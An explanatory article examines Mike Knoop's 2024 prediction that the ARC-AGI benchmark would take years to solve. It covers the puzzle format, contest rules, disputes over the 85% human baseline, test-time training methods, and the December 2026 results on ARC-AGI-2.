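# Mike Knoop's 2024 forecast that the ARC Prize would take years to win

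## What were ARC and the ARC Prize in June 2024?

Mike Knoop, co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize in June 2024 with the AI researcher François Chollet. On launch day Knoop told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that the contest's puzzle benchmark would probably take years to solve. Nobody won the contest for more than two years. Entrants first passed its 85% threshold in the results of 4 December 2026, on a harder version of the puzzles, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*. The large AI laboratories were much quicker on the original puzzles. A preview of OpenAI's o3 model reached 87% on them in December 2024, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*.

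### The puzzles

ARC is short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Chollet, then at Google and known for creating the Keras software library, published it in 2019 as a measure of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Chollet defines AGI as a system that can efficiently pick up new skills and solve problems it wasn't built or trained for. The organisers later added AGI to the benchmark's name, and the original version is now called ARC-AGI-1.

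Each puzzle, or task, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one unpaired grid. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule from the pairs, apply it to the unpaired grid and draw the result.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* shows a toy example with two-by-two grids, in which numbers stand for colours. In the first pair, the input has colour 1 in the top-left cell and three blank cells, and the output has colour 1 in all four. The second and third pairs start with a single cell at the bottom left, of colour 4 and colour 6 respectively, and that colour fills the output. The rule is to fill the grid with the colour of the one coloured cell. The test grid has colour 8 at the bottom right, so the answer is four cells of colour 8.

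A solver could get even this tiny case wrong. None of the three pairs contains colour 8, and none has its coloured cell on the right. A solver that used the rule "fill the grid with whatever colour is in the left column" would fit every example but fail the test.

Real tasks are bigger: *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes grids of up to 30 rows by 30 columns, with ten possible cell values and a median of three example pairs per task. The solver gets two attempts at each test grid. An answer counts only if it matches the solution exactly in shape, colour and position, so a full-sized grid with 899 of its 900 cells correct gets no credit. Some teams track the share of correct cells during development, but only as a diagnostic.

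### Why memory was supposed to be no help

Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, not the number of skills acquired. By that definition, a test that people can cram for measures preparation rather than intelligence. So humans wrote every ARC task by hand and gave each one a different logic. The tasks do assume "core knowledge", such as counting, symmetry, simple geometry, and the idea that a patch of cells can be an object that moves or bounces. Children have most of this knowledge by about the age of four.

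In 2024, ARC was most obviously a challenge to large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT, although the benchmark is older than most of them. Chollet argued to Patel that an LLM stores a huge number of small solution patterns and fetches the one that fits. On this view, more data and larger models raise scores on school-style tests without making the model any better at composing new solutions. Chollet considered even GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems on which the best models scored about 95%, a memorisation benchmark.

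Patel wondered whether the models were failing simply because they received each grid as a string of digits, which a person would also find hard to read. He suggested that models with proper vision might do far better. Chollet answered that the grids are small and easy to write out as a sequence, and that an LLM fine-tuned on some ARC tasks handles slight variations of those tasks well. This is decent evidence that the models could read the format and apply a rule they had been trained on. It doesn't rule out that better vision would help them find a new one.

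Chollet did not claim that the design was perfect. Some tasks resembled one another, and some might resemble material online. A team could also generate millions of ARC-like puzzles, train a model on them and hope that a few overlapped with the hidden ones. Chollet thought this defeated the purpose of the benchmark but could not promise that the approach would fail.

### Which puzzles a score refers to

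ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks, of which 800 are public: 400 easier ones for training and 400 harder ones, the public evaluation set, on which researchers check their progress. Another 100 hard tasks make up the private evaluation set, which decides the contest and which the organisers never send to an outside company's model. The remaining 100 are the semi-private evaluation set, which the organisers introduced in mid-2024 to test commercial models. Testing those models requires sending the tasks to their makers' servers, so some tasks could leak.

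People call a score on any of these sets "the ARC score", but the same system can score very differently from one set to another. The table gives results for the same systems on two of the sets, from ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*.

| System | Public evaluation set | Semi-private evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's method, using GPT-4o | 42% | 43% |
| icecuber, winner of the 2020 contest | 39% | 17% |
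| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% |

One explanation for the gaps is contamination, since the public tasks and their solutions are on GitHub, and the companies train their models on GitHub. But contamination cannot explain icecuber's drop from 39% to 17%, because icecuber is a brute-force search through combinations of grid operations and involves no language model. Its designer may have tuned it to the public examples, or the public tasks may be easier. ARC Prize had intended all the evaluation sets to be equally hard. It concluded from these results that they were not, but said it did not know exactly why. Some of the difference may also be luck, since a hidden set has only 100 tasks.

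People soon confused scores on the public and private tasks. About a week after the launch, the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris announced that Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had scored 51% with GPT-4o against a previous record of 34%. Melanie Mitchell's *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024) explains that the 51% came from a sample of the public evaluation tasks and the 34% from the private set. The table gives the verified figures for Greenblatt's method. They were still impressive, and his is the only system in the table that did no worse on the hidden tasks than on the public ones.

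### The contest and its rules

The contest opened on 11 June 2024 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and closed on 10 November. The prize pool was a little over $1 million, including $1 million from Knoop personally. At launch, the organisers offered a grand prize of $500,000 to the first team to reach 85% on the private evaluation set. They would also award $100,000 that year whether or not any team reached 85%, half for the top scores and half for the best paper explaining an approach.

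Each entry had 12 hours to attempt the 100 private tasks, or about seven minutes per task. It ran on a single Nvidia P100, a graphics chip that Patel put at roughly a tenth of the speed of the newer H100. Entries had no internet access, which ruled out GPT-4o, Claude and every other model available only through a company's servers. Openly downloadable models such as Llama 3 were allowed if they could run on the chip.

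People complained about these limits immediately. ARC Prize (2024) responded in a *Day 1 Update* that the allowance was already double that of the previous contest, because the 2023 record-holder had used all of its running time. Its main argument was that if intelligence means learning efficiently, a system that tries every possible program until one works shouldn't count as intelligent, and a cap on computing power discourages that approach. The ban on internet access was meant to prevent cheating and keep the hidden tasks hidden. The organisers also admitted that Kaggle's own costs constrained them and that they "have to pick a starting line somewhere."

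Winners had to put their code in the public domain. Knoop and Chollet thought it was harmful that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their methods, and they wanted the prize to encourage publication. If someone beat the benchmark in private, the prize would stay open until somebody published a reproducible solution.

Patel and many others wanted to know what the biggest models could do without the restrictions. Within a day of the launch, the organisers had a trial version of a second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, which they introduced officially on 27 June. It allowed internet access and commercial models, and it replaced the hardware limit with a spending limit of $10,000 per entry. Chollet and colleagues estimate that this bought about 1,000 times as much computing as a Kaggle entry could use. Entrants competed on the public evaluation set, and the organisers reran high scorers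 on the semi-private set to catch systems that had overfitted to the public tasks. The leaderboard offered no prize money, but ARC Prize refunded up to $2,500 of the cost of verifying a new record.

### Where the 85% came from

On the podcast, Knoop described the 85% target as the lower bound of the human average. Chollet had said earlier in the conversation that "average humans" scored about 85% when tested, that a smart person should manage 90 to 95%, and that even a five-year-old could score above 50%. The contest's launch text made a slightly stronger claim, quoted in *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2024) on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open: "Humans easily score 85% in ARC".

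The people tested were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and Patel doubted that someone who finds and navigates such a platform is the median human. Later in the interview, Patel added that psychology results from small samples often fail to replicate, and hoped that somebody would repeat the test.

The choice of tasks was a worse problem for the figure than the choice of people. The figure seems to come from a 2021 study at New York University, which Mitchell summarises. The researchers gave Mechanical Turk workers 40 tasks chosen at random from the easier training set, and on average about 84% of the workers solved each one. The day after the launch, ARC Prize acknowledged that it had wrongly presented 85% as average human performance on the evaluation tasks, when the published research covered only the easier ones. It corrected its website and called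 the target "somewhat arbitrary". The organisers had considered goals as high as 95 to 100%, and settled on 85% partly because of the existing research and partly to leave room for flaws in the benchmark.

Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks, and together they solved all of them. In a later New York University study, ten Mechanical Turk workers tried each public evaluation task, and for 99% of the tasks at least one of the ten succeeded. These results show that people can solve the puzzles, but not how an ordinary person working alone would score on the hard sets. Mitchell thought 84% was probably too high an estimate of that score. If so, the grand prize required a machine to do better than the average person, a harder target than the launch publicity implied.

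### The scores at the start

Plain language models scored very low. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored 0% on the public evaluation set when researchers prompted it directly with the puzzles. After four years of heavy scaling, GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private set with similar prompting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score of the commercial models on the leaderboard at the end of June, at 14%.

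The best system under contest conditions scored far higher than the frontier models of the day, which were something like a thousand times larger. It came from MindsAI, a team led by Jack Cole, and used a language model of only 240 million parameters. Its main technique was test-time training, which briefly retrains the model on each puzzle's examples before it answers. Chollet told Patel that without this step such a model scores only 1 or 2%.

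Reported scores for MindsAI on the private set range from 33% to 35%. Chollet and colleagues write 33% in their text but plot 34.3% on their chart of record scores, the organisers' launch material and Mitchell both give 34%, and Patel said 35%. In a set of 100 tasks, one puzzle is worth about one point, so these figures differ by a puzzle or two, and 34% is a fair figure to use. The 30% that ARC Prize lists for MindsAI in its history of the 2023 contest is harder to reconcile with the others. It is most likely the score when that contest closed, and the team probably improved its system afterwards.

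The winning score in 2020 had been about 20%, so the record had risen by some 14 points in four years and was still about 50 points short of the target. The benchmark was largely as hard as this slow progress suggested, but Chollet and colleagues mention that pooling all the entries to the 2020 contest, most of them brute-force searches, would have scored 49% on the private set. ARC Prize later accepted that such methods can solve a large fraction of the original tasks, and that these tasks carry little information about general intelligence. Old techniques could therefore have closed much of the gap between 34% and 85%, if somebody had a reason to put the work in. Ten days after the launch, the organisers' newsletter announced a new record of 39%.

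## What did Knoop predict, and why?

In the podcast episode, Knoop gave no probabilities and made no explicit forecast about LLMs working alone. He joined an hour in, after Patel and Chollet had argued about whether language models can reason, so the most specific doubt about those models came from Chollet. Near the start, Patel had asked what it would mean if the biggest model in a year's time scored 80%. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would manage it, but added that it could happen, perhaps through training on millions of similar puzzles.

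### What Knoop said on launch day

Knoop made his forecast while explaining what it would take to win the grand prize. "We don't expect that to happen this year," he said, then added, "My prior is that ARC is going to take years to solve." (A prior is an estimate made before new evidence arrives.) Elsewhere in the conversation, he made two promises about the prize money, said that solving ARC would require new ideas, and described what it would mean if ARC remained unsolved, though he gave dates for only some of these statements.

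| Knoop's statement | What would settle it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will reach 85% in 2024 | The contest's final scores | 10 November 2024 |
| ARC will "take years to solve" | At least two years without a solution | June 2026 |
| "If ARC survives three months from here, we'll up the prize" | An increase in the prize | From 11 September 2024 |
| The money stays on offer until someone publishes a reproducible solution | What the organisers do after a private success | Whenever one happens |
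| New ideas "are needed to beat ARC" | Agreement on what counts as a new idea | No date |
| Survival "adds strength to the argument that we've stalled out in progress" | No single result, since this is a claim about how to read the evidence | No date |

"Years" means at least two, but the meaning of "solve" is less clear. The natural reading is a winning entry under the contest rules, because Knoop was describing a contest that he planned to rerun annually until somebody reached 85%. But he also talked about somebody who "privately beats the ARC eval" without publishing, which suggests that a laboratory could beat the benchmark without winning the prize. The choice of reading matters because OpenAI passed 85% about two years before any contest entry did.

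The claim about new ideas has a different problem, which is that it is hard to refute. Two weeks after the launch, in Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, Knoop discussed Greenblatt's method, which has GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs and keeps those that reproduce the examples. He accepted that people might see its score as evidence that scale is enough, but he thought the loop around the model was novel, so the result still showed a need for new ideas. By that standard, almost any success would support the claim. About the only thing that could refute it is success by a larger model of the same kind, prompted directly with nothing built around it.

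Knoop's remark about stalled progress was also more careful than some later versions of it. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, an essay that summarises the episode, reports his view as being that ARC's survival makes a plateau in LLMs more plausible. Knoop didn't mention LLMs in that remark, and he said only that time would strengthen the argument. The publicity for the prize was blunter. Knoop and Chollet wrote at the launch that "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed", a line Mitchell quotes in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. The abstract for a talk Knoop gave that July, *Zapier Founder Mike Knoop on Automation to AGI* (2024), opens with the flat statement that progress toward AGI "has stalled out". So he did hold the stronger view, even though he didn't put it that way to Patel.

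### Firmer forecasts in the following weeks

Knoop told Sequoia Capital that, coming into 2024, he had expected it to take "at least three or four years" for anyone to reach the grand prize mark. Counted from the launch, that means mid-2027 at the earliest. The first weeks of the contest had made him more optimistic about its early stages. He thought a score of 50% by November was "quite likely", partly because combining the existing methods would probably get about that far, while 85% would be a pleasant surprise. The best score in the 2024 contest was 55.5%, according to ARC Prize.

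Knoop made his forecast about LLMs in July, four weeks after the launch, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The ARC Prize*. He suspected that current architectures would "maybe get 50 or 60%" and fall short of the grand prize, but didn't say when they would reach that score. The host, Nathan Labenz, said he would bet against Knoop on the strength of scaling alone. He also cited research suggesting that a language model internally runs something like a learning algorithm when it reads examples in its prompt.

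In his answer, Knoop narrowed the forecast considerably. He described an experiment on BERT, an early transformer (the type of neural network behind today's LLMs), in which researchers generated logic puzzles by two different procedures. A model trained on puzzles from one procedure scored 100% on new puzzles from that procedure. Its accuracy on puzzles from the other procedure fell as the chains of deduction got longer, eventually to below 50%. The researchers then set the network's weights by hand and got 100% on both kinds. Knoop concluded that the architecture might be good enough and the training method might be at fault.

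He had said much the same to Sequoia Capital when a host asked about combining LLMs with extra computation at inference time. He thought transformers might well be capable of this sort of reasoning, but that nobody had found the right training algorithm or outer loop. He was "less bullish" about LLMs "in their exact form", and expected one to be at most a component of the winning system. He did not rule out a descendant of GPT-4o passing 85%.

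Knoop also told Sequoia Capital's hosts that the winner would probably be an outsider to the field, since most earlier entrants had backgrounds in areas such as physics or video-game programming. He suggested to The Cognitive Revolution that the winning entry might be a model of about 7 billion parameters with 10,000 lines of code around it. He also expected any breakthrough with the big commercial models to reach the contest eventually. In the 2020 contest, others had matched each new high score within days, and he thought that knowing a score was possible would push people to find a cheaper way to reach it.

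### Why he expected a long wait

Language models had surprised Knoop once before he came to ARC. He told Patel that until January 2022 he thought he had "priced in" everything LLMs could do. Then a paper on chain-of-thought prompting showed that they do better if they write out their steps before answering. He gave up an executive role running about half of Zapier to work on AI research.

When he went back to ARC after that, he expected scores to be climbing towards human level, as they had on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. He was "really shocked" to find very little progress in four years. In later interviews he said that progress had been slowing. The record scores don't clearly show a slowdown, and the latest rise, of about five points, had taken only ten days.

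ARC may also have stayed unsolved because few people had tried it, not because it was especially hard. Knoop told Sequoia Capital that about nine in ten of the AI researchers he talked to in the San Francisco area knew of Chollet, but only one or two in ten had heard of the benchmark, and perhaps half of those were confusing it with another test called ARC. Chollet gave Patel the opposite explanation. He said that researchers flock to benchmarks on which somebody has already made progress, and that the big laboratories had tried ARC, done badly and published nothing. Both accounts are plausible, and the prize was a reasonable way to find out which was closer to the truth.

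Knoop's second reason was theoretical. He accepted Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and liked to illustrate it with games. AI systems had beaten people at chess, Go and poker, but engineers had needed new algorithms and new data for each game, whereas a person can pick up an unfamiliar card game in about an hour. Like Chollet, he thought LLMs couldn't combine what they had memorised to handle something really new. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that he had plugged the latest commercial models into published solutions from earlier contests and got around 20% without much further work.

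Knoop also thought that secrecy made new ideas less likely. OpenAI had published no technical details of GPT-4, and Google had published none for the long-context version of Gemini, whereas the transformer came out of years in which researchers published openly and built on one another's work. Funding favored language models too. By his rough count, investors put $20 billion into language-model startups in 2023 and a couple of hundred million into companies trying new approaches. (He called this a ratio of 20 to 1, though his figures make it about 100 to 1.) Closed research is a decent reason to expect slow progress in a public contest, but a much weaker reason to expect it inside the laboratories, which could still use whatever they kept to themselves.

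### "The longer it takes, the longer it takes"

Knoop's remaining reason was a saying he had picked up from an early statistician at Zapier. As he explained it to Sequoia Capital, the longer something has already taken, the longer you should expect the rest to take.

A simple formula captures the idea. It is an illustration, and Knoop made no such calculation. If a problem has stood for *t* years, the chance that it stands for at least *s* more is

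*t* / (*t* + *s*)

This follows from assuming that launch day fell at a random point in the benchmark's unsolved life. If *f* is the fraction of that life already over, the total life is *t*/*f* years. ARC lasts another *s* years only if *f* is less than *t*/(*t* + *s*), and because *f* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of that is also *t*/(*t* + *s*).

ARC was about 4.6 years old when the prize launched. The formula gives it a 70% chance of lasting two more years and a 50% chance of lasting until early 2029. Knoop predicted "three or four years", and the formula gives ARC a 61% chance of lasting three more years and a 53% chance of lasting four, so his forecast roughly matched the saying.

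The weak point is the assumption that launch day was a random moment. Knoop had picked that day to offer a million dollars, up from $20,000 in the 2020 contest, to get more people working on the problem. He told Sequoia Capital's hosts that a shortage of ideas was limiting progress, and that publicity was one of the best ways to get more of them. If he was right, the years before the prize were a poor guide to how long a solution would take once it launched.

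The number of teams gives a rough sense of how much this matters. About 300 competed in 2023, and ARC Prize counted 1,430 in 2024. If nearly five times as many teams means five times the effort, each year after the launch should count as about five earlier years, so *s* in the formula becomes 5*s*.

| ARC still unsolved at | Years after launch | Original formula | With five times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
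| The contest's close, November 2024 | 0.42 | 92% | 69% |
| Late December 2024 | 0.53 | 90% | 63% |
| Early December 2026 | 2.48 | 65% | 27% |

The number of teams is a crude measure of effort, and many of the new teams were probably beginners. Still, the adjustment has little effect on Knoop's forecast for 2024, but it makes the prize unlikely, rather than likely, to remain unwon through the end of 2026. Knoop knew that the prize was this kind of test, and told Patel that it would show "really quickly" whether there were easy ideas that nobody had tried.

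### Patel's case for a sudden jump

Patel thought the history of other benchmarks was a better guide than ARC's own. MMLU and MATH (a set of competition problems) had been presented as tests of general intelligence only a few years earlier, and models had since nearly maxed them out. Scores on such tests tend to rise slowly through 5%, 10% and 30% as models grow, and then sharply.

He also had an explanation for the pattern, based on OpenAI's results with coding problems. A small model might solve a problem once in a thousand attempts, a bigger one once in a hundred, and a bigger one still once in ten. Each step is a tenfold improvement, but on a percentage scale the first two barely show, while the next takes the score from 10% to 100%. Cole's small model was already at about 35% on ARC, so by this reasoning the rest should follow quickly.

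Chollet said that this was an empirical question, and that Cole's result wasn't due to scaling. Knoop pointed out that Cole used test-time training. Chollet explained that this lets a model assemble pieces it has memorised into a new solution, which an LLM with fixed weights cannot do. He compared this with traditional program search, which combines 100 or 200 hand-written operations in long and complicated ways. Cole's model had millions of building blocks but combined them only shallowly, and Chollet expected the best results from something in between.

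This is a good answer to anyone who took Cole's 35% as proof that bigger models would be enough, but a much weaker one to Patel's question about timing. If retraining on each puzzle had removed the main obstacle, scores could still jump as people improved the technique. Four years of slow progress don't settle the matter either, because Patel's pattern also predicts a slow start. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* calls the exchange "reference class tennis", a dispute over which past cases to use for comparison, although its author sides with Chollet on most of the underlying questions.

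### What would have changed Knoop's mind

Towards the end, Patel asked whether success on the public puzzles with a large commercial model would change his guests' views on AGI. Knoop first said that it would be motivating and that the contest would go on. A minute later he said that if someone turned up with a closed-source model and was "getting +50% with it", that "would probably update us".

Knoop could have meant a score above 50%, or a 50% improvement on the record of about 34%, which would be about 51%. He could also have meant a gain of 50 percentage points, to about 84%, which is nearly the grand prize target. A score above 50% fits the conversation best, since Patel had just told him that friends were getting 25% on the public puzzles with Claude 3 Opus. Knoop didn't say which set of puzzles he meant.

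The update he described was also modest. He said such a result might persuade the organisers to allow more computing power in the contest, and he never said what score would convince him that progress towards AGI hadn't stalled.

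## When was the prize won, and how?

Nobody won the prize on the terms Knoop described to Patel. The organisers retired the original puzzles in March 2025, after a single contest, and moved to a harder set. Four teams passed 85% on the harder puzzles in 2026, but by then the grand prize no longer depended on that threshold.

| Contest | Puzzles | Teams | Best score on the private set | Award for reaching 85% |
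|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 55.5% (MindsAI) | $600,000, unclaimed |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 24.03% (NVARC) | $700,000, unclaimed |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 8,466, including a separate ARC-AGI-3 contest | 91.25% (Yi-Chia Chen) | $150,000, shared by four teams |

### The 2024 contest

MindsAI, which held the record when the contest opened, raised it by about 21 points in five months. The team chose not to publish its code, so it could not receive a prize. The ARChitects won first place and $25,000 with a score of 53.5%. Guillermo Barbadillo and Agnis Liukis (who competed as "alijs") came next with 40% each.

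The best score on the second leaderboard, which allowed far more computing power, was 53.6%, almost the same as the ARChitects' score. Chollet and colleagues took this as a sign that better algorithms might beat the benchmark without massive computing power. The comparison is loose, because the two leaderboards used different hidden sets, which may not be equally hard.

### How test-time training works

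Both of the leading teams used test-time training, which changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, for each puzzle. An ordinary language model's weights are already fixed when it sees a puzzle. According to Chollet and colleagues, no model that predicted the answer grid directly with fixed weights had scored above 11%.

The details vary between teams, but a typical system works like this:

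1. Before the contest, the team trains a model on a large number of ARC-like puzzles. The public tasks are too few for this, so teams generate more. One collection available in 2024 contained 400,000 puzzles.
2. When the system receives a hidden puzzle, it makes altered copies by rotating or mirroring the grids and swapping the colours.
3. It turns the copies into practice problems. It hides the output of one example pair, shows the model the other pairs, and adjusts the weights to bring the model's prediction closer to the hidden output.
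4. The retrained model predicts the output for the real test grid, usually several times, from differently altered copies. The system reverses the alterations and compares the answers.
5. It submits the two answers that hold up best, then goes back to the original weights for the next puzzle.

The two-by-two puzzle described earlier shows why the altered copies help. A solver could wrongly learn to copy the colour in the left column, but in a mirrored copy the coloured cell is on the right, so that rule fails. Swapping colours also gives the model practice with colour 8, which appears in the test grid but in none of the examples. The system has to mirror a whole puzzle at once because some rules have a direction. If it mirrored only some of the examples, objects might fall to the bottom in one and rise to the top in another, and the examples would contradict each other.

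In the fourth step, the system compares its answers with each other because it never sees the solution and so can't check them against it. A model that has found the right rule should give the same answer whichever way round the puzzle is, while one that hasn't will often give different answers. The ARChitects contributed a version of this test, along with new ways of altering the puzzles. They used a model with 8 billion parameters, over 30 times as many as MindsAI's 2023 model.

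All this had to fit into about seven minutes per puzzle. Some teams retrained the whole model each time, while others used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which needs less computing power. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

One could object to the preparation in the first step. At the launch, Chollet had worried that teams would train on millions of generated puzzles, and contestants later did. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later system whose builders generated more than 2.3 million puzzles for a model of about 200 million parameters. But models with fixed weights had access to the same kind of training data and scored no higher than 11%, so most of the gain probably came from adapting to each puzzle.

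Public scores may overstate how well these systems perform. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, who won second prize for their paper on test-time training, scored 62.8% on the public evaluation set but 47.5% on the semi-private one. The organisers treated a gap of more than 10 points as evidence of overfitting, and this gap was about 15 points.

### Combining it with program synthesis

Test-time training produces a grid without stating the rule behind it, whereas program synthesis expresses the rule as a short program. The system can run that program on the example inputs and reject it if any output is wrong, but the search may never find a program that works.

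In late 2023, researchers noticed that the two methods tended to solve different puzzles. Li and colleagues, who won the $50,000 first prize for papers, studied this in detail and built a system that uses both. It first looks for a program that reproduces every example. If it can't find one, it predicts the grid directly.

Combining test-time training with program search was promising, but it doesn't explain the top scores of 2024. Barbadillo used both methods and scored 40%, the same as Liukis, who used brute-force program search with no language model. The ARChitects scored more than 13 points higher with test-time training and no program search.

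### Did Knoop keep his promise to raise the prize?

Knoop had promised a bigger prize if ARC survived for three months, and it reached that mark on 11 September 2024. By early October the grand prize had risen from $500,000 to $600,000, and the money for the best papers from $50,000 to $75,000. Chollet and colleagues list the new amounts but don't say when or why they changed.

Knoop kept the promise as he worded it. The benchmark survived and the prize went up at about the right time, although the organisers may have had other reasons for raising it. At the launch they had allocated $600,000 of a pool of just over $1 million. The new awards came to $725,000, so the whole increase could have come from money already in the pool. The organisers raised the grand prize again in 2025, to $700,000.

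### Why the organisers changed the puzzles

ARC Prize (2024) announced the 2024 results and repeated its commitment to run the contest every year "until ARC-AGI is defeated". It also listed several faults in the original private set. The set contained only 100 tasks and had not changed since 2019. Contestants had made thousands of attempts at it, and each score gave them a little information about which methods suited those tasks. Brute-force search could also solve too many of them. Chollet and colleagues estimated that even Greenblatt's method would reach 85% if GPT-4o wrote about 100 million programs per puzzle, at a cost of millions of dollars for the set.

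In December 2024, Chollet reported that a large combination of that year's Kaggle entries scored 81% on the private set, another sign that the test was wearing out. This may overstate how close anyone was to winning. The similar figure for the 2020 contest, 49%, counts every puzzle that at least one team solved, but a real entry has only two guesses and no way of knowing which team's answer is right. Still, 81% is hard to reconcile with ARC Prize's claim that five months of "intense scrutiny" was strong evidence that "the solution does not yet exist". Most of the pieces of a solution probably existed, but nobody had combined them within the contest limits.

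ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 and the 2025 contest on 24 March 2025. From then on, nobody could win a grand prize by solving the original puzzles. The change probably delayed the first score above 85%, since teams that had scored over 50% on the old puzzles had to start again from near zero on the new ones.

### What makes ARC-AGI-2 harder

The new puzzles have the same format as the old ones but more complicated rules. According to the organisers' paper *ARC-AGI-2*, a puzzle may require several rules at once, or a chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. In other puzzles, a rule applies differently depending on context, or the examples give a shape a symbolic meaning. To take a made-up case, the examples might show that two holes in a shape mean "blue" and three mean "red", and the solver would have to recolour every shape in the test grid.

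Rules like these are awkward to write as programs. Jeremy Berman, who had led the second leaderboard in 2024, first used a language model to write Python functions, kept those that did best on the examples, and had the model improve them. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* explains that the rules in ARC-AGI-2 were often too complex for this, so his new version wrote instructions in plain English and a second model carried them out. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, from Trelis, reports that two developers spent about three months on models that write Python and ended with 1.67% on the semi-private set, equivalent to two puzzles out of 120.

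The organisers also tested the new puzzles on people more carefully than they had the old ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and that at least two of them solved every task the organisers included. As with the old puzzles, this testing doesn't show how an average person would score, because a task that eight out of ten people failed could still qualify. The organisers still kept the 85% threshold.

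### The 2025 contest

The returning teams' scores are the best measure of how much harder the new puzzles were. The ARChitects fell from 53.5% to 16.5%, and MindsAI from 55.5% to 12.6%, despite another year of work and better hardware. Each entry now had four of NVIDIA's L4 chips instead of one P100, though it had to attempt 240 puzzles in the same 12 hours, or three minutes each.

The winner was NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. They fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on a large collection of generated puzzles, then retrained it on each hidden puzzle. Their method built on what the ARChitects had published the year before. ARC Prize (2025) reports that the system cost $0.20 per task to run. NVARC scored 24.03%, a record for the private set but less than a third of the score required for the grand prize.

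The organisers had also changed the rules to prevent a repeat of MindsAI's decision to keep its method secret. Teams now had to share their solutions before they saw their final scores. MindsAI took third place this time, and its code is public.

### The results of December 2026

Submissions for the 2026 contest closed on 2 November, and the organisers announced the results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, or roughly 110 of the 120 private puzzles. Tufa Labs came second, and two more teams also passed 85%. Faisal reports that all the winning solutions are open source and run without an internet connection. They therefore meet the condition Knoop cared about most, a published solution that others can reproduce.

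It is much less clear how Chen did it. Faisal attributes the year's results to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", but that would describe many entries since 2024 and doesn't explain why Chen's scored almost four times as high as NVARC's.

Other work from 2026 at least shows that reusing the previous winner wasn't enough. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built AlexNot, a program search with no neural network. Alone, it solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each, so program synthesis could solve some of the new puzzles. It finished all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes, which left almost all of the 12 hours for NVARC's published system. Together they scored 31.53% on the contest's running leaderboard. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million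 parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Both results are well above the 2025 record but about 50 points short of the threshold. Chen and the other three teams must have found something considerably better, unless they had much stronger models to start with.

The contest on ARC-AGI-3, the newer benchmark of small interactive games, had a separate $700,000 grand prize. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* rules required an entry to score 100% to win it. Tufa Labs had the best score, 72.56%, so the prize remains unclaimed.

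### What the 2026 grand prize was for

Faisal writes that a score above 85% on ARC-AGI-2 unlocked the grand prize. That was true of the earlier contests, but the organisers changed the terms for 2026 and then changed them again.

Before the contest opened in March, ARC Prize promised in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* that the grand prize would go to the top scorer, whatever the score, because this was to be the last official contest on these puzzles. First place was worth $425,000 if the winner published the solution and met some other conditions. A separate $200,000 bonus would go to the first eligible solution to reach 85%.

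ARC Prize later divided the same $700,000 differently:

| Award | Amount | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress prizes | $275,000, including $75,000 for first place | The eight highest scores |
| Grand prize | $275,000 | The best write-up of a solution |
| Bonus | $150,000 | The first eligible solution to reach 85% |

Judges marked the write-ups from 0 to 5 on six equally weighted criteria. There was no minimum score on the puzzles, so in principle a team could have won the grand prize with a puzzle score of 40%, or missed it with 90%. Earning the bonus therefore corresponds to winning the original grand prize, and four teams earned it.

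Faisal's figure of $150,000 for the bonus matches the later terms, but the four teams shared money that was meant for the first of them. The organisers could do this because ARC Prize had reserved the right to issue more or fewer awards than advertised.

Chen almost certainly also won the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) names Chen as the winner, and Chen's reported winnings support this. Faisal puts the total at roughly $450,000. First place, the grand prize and an equal quarter of the bonus come to $387,500, and the rest could have come from the contest's paper awards and second place on ARC-AGI-3. Without the grand prize, Chen would have needed more than $300,000 from those two sources. That is unlikely, because the paper awards offered $450,000 across all the winning papers, according to ARC Prize's *Paper Prize*, and another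 team took first place.

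## Did language models stall, as Knoop's argument suggested?

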